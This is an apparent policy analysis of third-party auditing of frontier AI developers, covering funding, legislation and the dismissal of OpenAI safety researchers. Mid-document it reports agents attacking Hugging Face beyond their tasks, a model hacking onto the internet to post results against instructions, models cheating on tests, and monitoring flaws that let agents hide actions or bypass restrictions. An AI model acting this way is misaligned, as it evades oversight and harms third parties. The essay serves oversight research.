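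Transluce accepted stricter terms for a six-week assignment and can't publish results about internal-only models. Such results may be among the most important, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included one running on an unreleased model. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's conditions in a personal capacity two months earlier. Transluce may reasonably have preferred narrow access to none, especially since OpenAI intends to offer it broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027. Its choice suggests that a small evaluator acting alone cannot insist on the Forum's conditions. If the leading evaluators all refused any contract without a right to publish, a developer would find it harder to use competition between them to get stricter terms.

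Even an evaluator with good written terms may hold back to keep its access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). METR admitted to a similar pressure in its report on OpenAI. An auditor also has a reason to disclose what it finds, because nobody will trust its next report if it is caught leaving out something serious, but this works only if outsiders can eventually discover the omission.

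### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an auditor who may ask anything learns little if employees are afraid to answer. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promises outside auditing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side.

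Two of the three researchers linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

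Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access. Koch said Wang opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quoted a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. METR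 declined to comment.

OpenAI does not appear to have published details of the further breach by December, and the researchers have not proved that it acted in retaliation. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee whose job is to help investigators might give them something the company's procedures did not allow, sincerely believing that this was part of the job. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, saw clear, good rules as an important early test of the company's intentions.

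The November agreements set clearer but narrow rules. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments.

Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and an audit shouldn't report rumours as findings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But the rule does little to help an employee who wants to warn an assessor without the company knowing, because the assessor would have to tell OpenAI before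 the conversation got very far.

The dismissals may discourage staff from speaking up, whoever is right about the reasons. Balesni said that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he has a dispute with the company, but employees who read it may still keep quiet. OpenAI could counter this by giving staff a confidential channel to assessors and having someone outside management review any dismissal connected with its use. Anthropic has told its staff to treat METR's team much like colleagues, which is more encouraging, though nobody outside the company yet knows how it will treat an employee who tells the team something embarrassing.

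### Who else could pay?

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares developers paying evaluators directly to the bond-ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. Developers could contribute voluntarily or through a levy, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power.

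A levy is the most promising alternative because developers have the money and a company could not reduce its bill by complaining about a report. But it needs a law, and whoever distributes the money would have great influence over which auditors survive, and developers would lobby to control that role. A voluntary pool could start sooner, but it would give large contributors leverage. If five developers contributed equally, any one of them could remove a fifth of the budget by withdrawing.

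Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point to a German precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. Boilers were numerous and failed often enough for insurers to learn from experience. An AI catastrophe may have no useful precedent, and its cost could far exceed the limit of any policy. The insurer would lose only the insured amount, so it would have little reason to pay for investigating the risk of losses above that limit.

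Philanthropy can pay for work that no customer wants, and it has allowed METR to decline developers' money. It is also probably the quickest source of funding, because a donor needs neither a new law nor an industry agreement. But donors have their own views about AI, some may have investments or friends in the industry, and they can lose interest. An auditor with one dominant donor is independent of developers but still open to outside influence. Even several generous foundations might struggle to pay for permanent teams inside every developer.

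Public funding would spread the cost over taxpayers and could support long-term work. But governments have their own priorities, which may include beating a rival country or attracting investment. They can also spend too little. CAISI's annual budget, for example, would not pay for permanent teams at several developers.

Changing who pays the auditor also does not solve the problem of access. An auditor paid entirely from a levy would still depend on the developer for passwords, documents and conversations. Unless the law required the developer to admit the auditor, the developer could end the relationship after a harsh report, just as it could if it paid the auditor directly.

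### State institutes under the same questions

Developers do not choose or pay AISI and CAISI. A company that dislikes AISI's results can't turn to a more lenient British institute, so ratings shopping is much less of a problem. But it can decline to take part or offer less access. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reported that developers had followed through unevenly on their 2023 pledges to AISI. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given it models before release, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had.

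An institute therefore has some of METR's reasons to be tactful. If it publishes a damaging result, it may get a weaker version of the next model or less time with it. AISI's detailed report on its own failed test is good evidence of candour, but it mainly embarrassed AISI. Its report that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier models is better evidence, because that result was unwelcome to a company whose cooperation AISI needs.

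The institutes also answer to ministers or presidents, who may want good relations with the same companies. A minister can cut an institute's budget, change its mission or discourage it from publishing. The autumn dispute over AISI's access showed that even a foreign government can interfere. CAISI stopped publishing its safety reports and reportedly came under closer White House supervision, and neither change required payment from a developer.

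Staff who move between the institutes and the companies create another possible conflict of interest. An official who tests a model may later want a job with its developer. Haven noted that leading AI researchers in the private sector could earn nearly $1 million a year, far more than governments usually pay. The institutes could impose a waiting period, as Congress did for auditors, but a strict rule might deter the people they most need.

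Governments could take fairly simple steps to protect their testers from political pressure. They could appoint directors for fixed terms, let the testing institute decide what to publish, subject to a narrow security review, and announce a publication date before anyone knows the results. If a minister then held back a report, the missed deadline would be public.

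## Standards, accreditation and legal force

Suppose METR spends a year inside Anthropic and concludes that the company monitors its AI agents adequately. An insurer relying on that verdict would need to know what METR counted as adequate, since another assessor might have accepted less. The insurer would also want evidence of METR's competence besides its reputation, and would take the verdict more seriously if an unfavourable one could have had consequences for Anthropic. Financial audits address these concerns because auditors work to published standards, can lose their licences for careless work, and can get a client into serious trouble by refusing to approve its accounts.

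AI auditing began to acquire standards, accreditation and legal force in 2026, but no jurisdiction has all three. Illinois made annual audits compulsory and set fines, but it does not license auditors. California will approve auditors and can withdraw its approval, but no company has to hire one. The European Union can impose much larger fines, though its code of practice calls for outside tests of models rather than audits of companies.

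| Rule | Who is examined | On what | By whom | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | A third party the developer hires | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Only companies that volunteer | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors, some of them approved by the state | No duty to publish audits; approved auditors report yearly on their methods | The auditor can lose its approval |
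| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Those risks, model by model | Qualified independent evaluators | The Commission's AI Office | None under the code itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Compliance and systemic risk | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

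### Illinois makes audits compulsory

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called it the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply.

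The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects the weights, and manages risks from models it uses internally. An auditor would therefore have reason to look at internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the developer sets its own thresholds and could still comply if it set them unreasonably high.

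The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the audit also covers this rule, as the wording suggests, the auditor has to consider whether the company's evidence reasonably supports a claim such as "our model cannot help a novice make a pathogen". That would be much closer to the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. An auditor who read the duty narrowly could check only that the right documents were on the company's website.

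Even a broad reading of the Act leaves out many harms. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, specified crimes without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. Harm that builds up slowly across many users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, does not count.

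The auditor must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards of that name, but nobody has written comparable ones for frontier AI, so the first auditors will largely decide what the phrase requires. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring specialists for the job, but a small group of specialists might struggle to show that it follows auditing standards.

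The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The Act's fines apply only to developers, so an auditor that signs a careless report risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under another law.

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, but they may require the auditor to read everything on site and take no notes. The Act does not mention interviews. Its whistleblower section protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor among the people they may safely tell. The dismissals at OpenAI show why that omission matters, and legislators could correct it with a short amendment.

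The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, a term the Act does not define. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets or national security, and must describe and justify them. State officials also get the redacted copy. The Act gives them no clear right to the full version, although it exempts that version from public-records requests if they do obtain it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

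A developer that skips the required audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, the second of their assurance levels, costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. But the attorney general might treat the missing report as a second violation, and a large company would attract a lot of bad publicity. The Act also doesn't say how thorough the audit must be, so a developer could buy one at the lowest level for $300,000 to $600,000. The lower price makes skipping the audit less tempting, but it also encourages developers to choose a shallow one.

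An unfavourable audit report carries no fine by itself, but a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, and the attorney general could use the auditor's findings as evidence. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work. It compares the change to the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

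### California approves auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier draft would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gave the state's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run that version.

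SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. These must at least cover whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical skill and can reach conclusions free of the client's control. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. Auditors may take money from the companies they assess, at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an auditor, for reasons that include misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

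SB 813 gives California a way to discipline auditors, which Illinois lacks. But California's criteria for approving auditors may not be ready until the day the Illinois audits begin, so developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any. The bill also expressly does not require anyone to hire an auditor, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. Auditors who lose California's approval can therefore keep working for any client still willing to hire them.

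Legislators had considered giving the scheme more force. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive drafts. In an early draft, a developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. Under the final text, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

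The final version gives developers less incentive to get certified, but it is safer. Nobody yet knows how often certified models will cause harm, and strong legal protection would have made a lenient auditor very valuable to its clients. A developer can still tell a court that it paid for a serious audit, and the injured person's lawyers can point to anything the auditor missed.

The drafters also changed what the audit covers. One draft defined a covered audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final text defines it as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors can perform this check more reliably with present methods, but it provides less evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

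California may yet go further. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Newsom assembled a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require evaluators inside the most advanced developers and whether it should define an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026. Even if it recommends both, the legislature would probably have to pass another law to make either compulsory.

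### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits. Its definitions and thresholds, like those in California's SB 53, closely resemble the Illinois law's, but Illinois added the audit duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer is likely to write one safety framework for all three states. If it does, the Illinois auditor will check the same document that officials in New York and California rely on, and those officials will be able to read the redacted audit report.

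The FRONTIER Act, one of two proposals in Congress on outside checks, would put testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports it, and in September Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote. A requirement to test a model does not by itself make anyone examine the company, so the bill's value as an audit law would depend on how Congress defines the testing.

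The other proposal, a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", comes closer to a complete system. DLA Piper reports that the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to retain them to perform audits. This would combine the Illinois duty with licensing, which is stronger than California's approval. Two legislators, one from each party, released the draft, but it is still far from becoming law. Virginia has taken the smaller step of telling officials to study whether such a scheme is feasible.

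Illinois lets a developer follow designated federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. A federal law that required only testing would not meet that condition, so Congress would have to expressly override the state law to remove the audit requirement.

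### Europe's code and the Commission's powers

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole European market. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, one-tenth of Illinois's threshold. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

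The code has two exceptions to this rule. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. This exception is sensible for small updates, but it depends on the company's judgement of similarity. A company is also excused if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

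The second exception means that the duty is weakest when evaluators are scarce. The drafters probably had little choice, because a strict rule would have stopped companies from releasing models whenever a handful of evaluators were busy. A company could abuse the exception by offering poor terms and reporting that nobody suitable had accepted. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could guard against this by asking to see the terms.

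Signatories to the code send the AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary. The evaluators assess the model and would not normally check whether the company kept its promises. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignores the code can no longer use it to show compliance with the AI Act.

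Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the documents it requested from the provider were not enough to judge compliance. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access.

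Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the limit for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. If a developer refuses to admit a private auditor, the auditor can do little more than publish the refusal. But Article 92 provides for investigations when the Commission sees a need, not every year, so a company that gives no cause for concern may never be investigated.

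### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump, deals with many of the same subjects as the Illinois law. It covers internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but unlike the Illinois law, it has no legal force. No official could fine a signatory for presenting a week's work by a friendly consultant as an audit.

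A company that told customers it was keeping the accord while breaking it might face a claim for deceiving them. Such a claim would enforce the safety promise only indirectly, and only if somebody discovered the breach. The accord almost certainly doesn't qualify as a substitute for the Illinois audit, because the Illinois General Assembly allowed substitution only by a federal law, regulation or guidance document that itself requires independent audits.

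The accord has the advantage of speed, since the Illinois audits begin 15 months after it. Until then, American developers have no legal duty to let an auditor in. Signatories could use the time to try different kinds of audit. The accord would be more useful if each signatory published the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the standard applied, so that outsiders could at least tell whether the company had kept its word.

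### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit body to supervise AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the inspection board that Congress created after the Enron scandal. The body would write standards, to which the government would give final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope that being outside the government would let it change its rules about as fast as the industry changes its products.

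Inspecting finished audits would bring the greatest benefit. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. An inspector with the auditor's working papers could see, for instance, that the auditor had declared a company's monitoring adequate after looking at five alarms, all chosen by the company. The auditor would then risk more than its reputation. Inspectors would also need access to developers' secrets, so more people would have to keep them confidential.

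Brundage and colleagues expect the evaluation field to set up a separate accreditation programme, with several grades of certificate and endorsements for specialties. A group of biologists could then qualify to examine claims about pathogens without proving that it understands computer security. Audits of whole companies would need consortia or subcontractors, because few organisations cover every field. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and colleagues list skills ranging from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health.

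#### Standards that come too early

A standard may preserve methods that have stopped working. Officials writing a standard in early 2024 might well have specified black-box tests, which outside evaluators almost always used at the time. An auditor could now comply fully with that standard while using tests that the model recognises as tests. Government bodies often take years to revise a rule, and developers may resist a change once they have built their procedures around the old version.

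Illinois fixes the auditor's duties but leaves the choice of tests open by referring to accepted standards and best practices, and such loose wording makes it hard to prove that an auditor has done a bad job. A supervising body could write firm rules now on access, record-keeping, sampling and conflicts of interest, which change slowly, and put the recommended tests in an annex that expires every year. If nobody renewed the annex, auditors would have to justify their own choice of tests, but the record-keeping rules would still be useful.

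Standards can also protect the companies that help write them. SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that officials do not, but their companies will help write the criteria for their own auditors and might favour tests they already pass. Established audit firms have a similar interest in requiring paperwork that newcomers would find expensive.

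Smaller developers seem to be at less risk from the laws passed so far. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois revenue threshold 0.2 per cent of its revenue, and companies below the threshold need no audit. Small audit organisations have more reason to worry about accreditation. A requirement for, say, 50 permanent staff and ten years of audited accounts would favour consulting firms over the specialist groups that have found most of the published faults.

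#### Doing the minimum

O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, responding to a related worry that companies may test for show, argued that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

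Both views are probably right about different companies. Anthropic volunteered for METR's pilot, and might have been more guarded if the law had required it to take part. A company that never wanted an auditor would not be audited without a legal duty. The worst outcome would be for a developer to drop a thorough voluntary audit in 2028 because a cheaper one meets Illinois's legal requirement. State officials could discourage this by publishing the scope and length of each company's audit side by side.

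A bad audit could also have consequences other than fines. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits from companies that sell them AI, with especially strict rules in health and defence. A developer that could lose a large defence contract would take an auditor's criticism more seriously than one that faces a $1 million fine. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, since an insurer that has to cover a risk has a reason to ask for an audit.

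### Are there enough auditors?

Annual company audits look affordable. Five frontier developers have testing agreements with CAISI, and counting Meta there are six companies to audit. Based on the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditing all six would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year at the lowest assurance level and $6 million or more at AAL-2. METR alone has funding commitments of roughly $71 million. If continuous audits at AAL-3 cost $5 million a year per developer, all six would cost $30 million a year, which METR's commitments would cover for a little over two years.

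Auditing every release would be much more expensive. Anthropic released at least five models between 9 June and 22 September 2026 (Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5), a pace of about 15 a year. At that pace, all six developers together would release 90 models a year, and giving each model an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $90 million a year in total. Much of that work would be repetitive, because several releases may share one underlying model. It would make more sense to audit the company every year and, after each release, check only what had changed.

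These estimated costs are small compared with the $400 million or more a year that Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest in the field. But nobody has published the cost of a completed audit at AAL-2 or above, so the estimates are untested.

Qualified auditors will be harder to find than the money to pay them. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at six developers would need 36 people, who would cost $18 million a year at $500,000 each for pay and overheads. Critics think six people are too few for one developer, and doubling the teams and then adding a third more staff for rotation would raise the total to 96. The auditors would need to understand frontier models well enough to catch mistakes by the engineers who build them, and the developers are trying to hire the same people, often for more money.

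An accreditation programme could help auditors train newcomers, but at first its examiners and inspectors would have to come from the same small group of auditors. Each auditor could cover more documents by having an AI system do more of the reading, though METR found such help unreliable when it investigated OpenAI. Legislators who want compulsory audits to be thorough may therefore have to start with the few largest developers and extend the requirement to others as more auditors qualify.

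## Would audits repeat what government testing already achieves?

With so few qualified auditors, it would be wasteful for them to redo work that AISI and CAISI already do. In its strongest form, the argument that audits would do exactly that has four premises:

1. Government testers and private auditors examine the same things.
2. Both have comparable access.
3. Both reach the same findings.
4. Developers make the same corrections in response to either.

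If all four are true, auditing a developer whose models the government has already tested adds little besides cost. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, two teams could see the same evidence and agree about it, but still affect the developer differently because only one of them publishes its findings.

### OpenAI's letter to California

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument. OpenAI came closest in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, recommended that California treat frontier developers as complying with its requirements once they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He wanted to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies", and argued that national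 bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that large firms can absorb compliance costs but new ones often cannot.

Lehane was objecting to overlapping state rules and did not mention private audits. One of the two substitutes he offered, the EU code, calls for independent outside evaluators. But if California had adopted his proposal and later made audits compulsory, a developer could have avoided them by signing an agreement with CAISI. As Lehane worded the proposal, the agreement alone would have been enough, whatever CAISI found.

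The blogger nomadsvagabonds replied in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that CAISI's agreements are often voluntary and tailored to specific tests, so they are not equivalent to full compliance. The blogger also pointed out that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety protocols, whereas the EU code treats public disclosure as optional. The first objection is convincing, because letting officials measure how well a model can hack gives them no evidence that its developer reports its own incidents honestly.

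### The model and the company around it

The first premise is partly true of models, since an institute and an auditor might both test whether a model helps with cyber-attacks or whether its filter blocks questions about pathogens. But Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. CAISI concentrates on national security, which includes much of the deliberate misuse but little of the social harm. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wants independent testing to cover privacy and the reliability of public information as well.

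Audits and government testing differ more on what a company does with its models before release. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). He expects a capable model with the wrong aims to do damage during training or internal tests, before anyone outside the company has seen it. If he is right, a test of the final checkpoint would come too late.

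The break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes it alongside another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Officials who test models shortly before launch could not have prevented either incident, because neither involved a version that OpenAI had released or was about to release.

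Government tests of finished models did find relevant behaviour, though. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger Zvi, cites AISI's finding that Sol tried to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time. In at least half of those cases, it had noticed the rule it was breaking. AISI also found that when the related models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cheated, they most often attacked a system other than the target, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. AISI published findings on cheating in July, the month of the attack, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of them in time. AISI also could not have learned from testing Sol that OpenAI would leave more than a thousand agents unmonitored on a set of hacking exercises.

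### Would auditors have caught it?

An auditor would have had little chance of foreseeing the whole attack. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected them to a package registry. Even a good security team might have overlooked it.

The lack of supervision would have been much easier to find. Zvi wrote in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI had received repeated warnings, that its models regularly broke out of closed environments, and that it ran the test without meaningful supervision. If that is accurate, an auditor who read the company's incident records in June would have had good reason to ask which hacking tests had live monitoring. When California sued OpenAI in November, ITPro reported that the state's attorney general alleged the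 break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company. An auditor would want to know how many of those incidents happened before the break-in.

A pilot that began soon after the attack suggests what outsiders might have found. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

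Two people found serious faults in three weeks, but they had come to look at monitoring, just after an incident had made its importance obvious. An auditor with a broader assignment in the spring might have spent those weeks on biological filters. If OpenAI had 40 internal test projects and the auditor examined ten at random, the chance of including the one that went wrong would have been 25 per cent. A sensible auditor would improve that chance by starting with tests that switch off safeguards and tell a model to hack. But an auditor who finished in January could not have examined an exercise that began in July.

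An audit that covered OpenAI's internal tests would probably have found the weak supervision, which an audit of the public products would have missed. OpenAI might still have ignored the finding, as it had apparently ignored earlier warnings.

Governments could extend their testing in the same direction. UK AISI has suggested testing a model whenever it overtakes the previous best during training, and again when outside research makes existing models more capable. Officials could also ask to inspect internal tests. The first premise doesn't fit most of what the institutes do now, but it could become more accurate.

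### Where each sees more

Government testers often have better access to the model, and they know more about attackers, partly from secret intelligence. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. Lehane made much the same point in the strongest part of his letter to Newsom.

Making up for this disadvantage can be very expensive for private testers. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, told Axios that EquiStamp had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. To do this responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy knowledge of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would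 cost $500,000 to $1 million, which is at least about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit. An intelligence agency may already know of suitable flaws, but using them in a test would risk exposing them.

Many private testers also have worse access to the model itself. Axios reported that researchers often share one API connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Some now get days with a model where they once had weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to access being voluntary, because testers have to avoid upsetting the company. Government testers depend on voluntary access too, but a company has more reasons to please a government.

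Third-party auditors, however, usually see more inside the company than government testers do. The two researchers in the summer pilot saw OpenAI's internal code and documentation and could talk to some of its technical staff. AISI has seen some internal documents, such as OpenAI's policy on biological misuse, but mostly to help it attack a particular safeguard. The two kinds of access are hard to rank because someone who knows how a foreign laboratory makes nerve agents will notice different faults from someone who has read a developer's monitoring code.

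### The same model, assessed twice

The third premise is the hardest to test because few models have public results from both a government institute and a private body. The table lists four models that both kinds of organisation have examined, whether or not both published results.

| Model | Government institute | Private body | Did they ask the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI: it completed an average of 16 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack | Redwood Research: graders saw its reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training samples | No |
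| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI: it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and tried to cheat 7.8 per cent of the time (reported by Zvi) | Redwood Research: graders saw its reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI: it tried to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time (reported by Zvi) | METR: agents, some of them running on Sol, attacked Hugging Face although they recognised that this was outside their tasks | Partly |
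| GPT-6 Astra | AISI: it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models | SecureBio: examined what it can do in biology | No |

The assessors agree only about Sol. AISI's own tests and METR's review of transcripts from OpenAI's tests both found models breaking rules that the models had noticed. The behaviour is therefore less likely to have been a quirk of one test, though both sets of evidence came from hacking exercises. The two sets of figures can't be compared, because AISI counted attempts to cheat, while METR reconstructed what a group of cooperating agents did over several days.

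For the two Claude models, the findings do not overlap. AISI found that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking networks, while Redwood's analysis covered an error in the model's training that might have made its reasoning less trustworthy.

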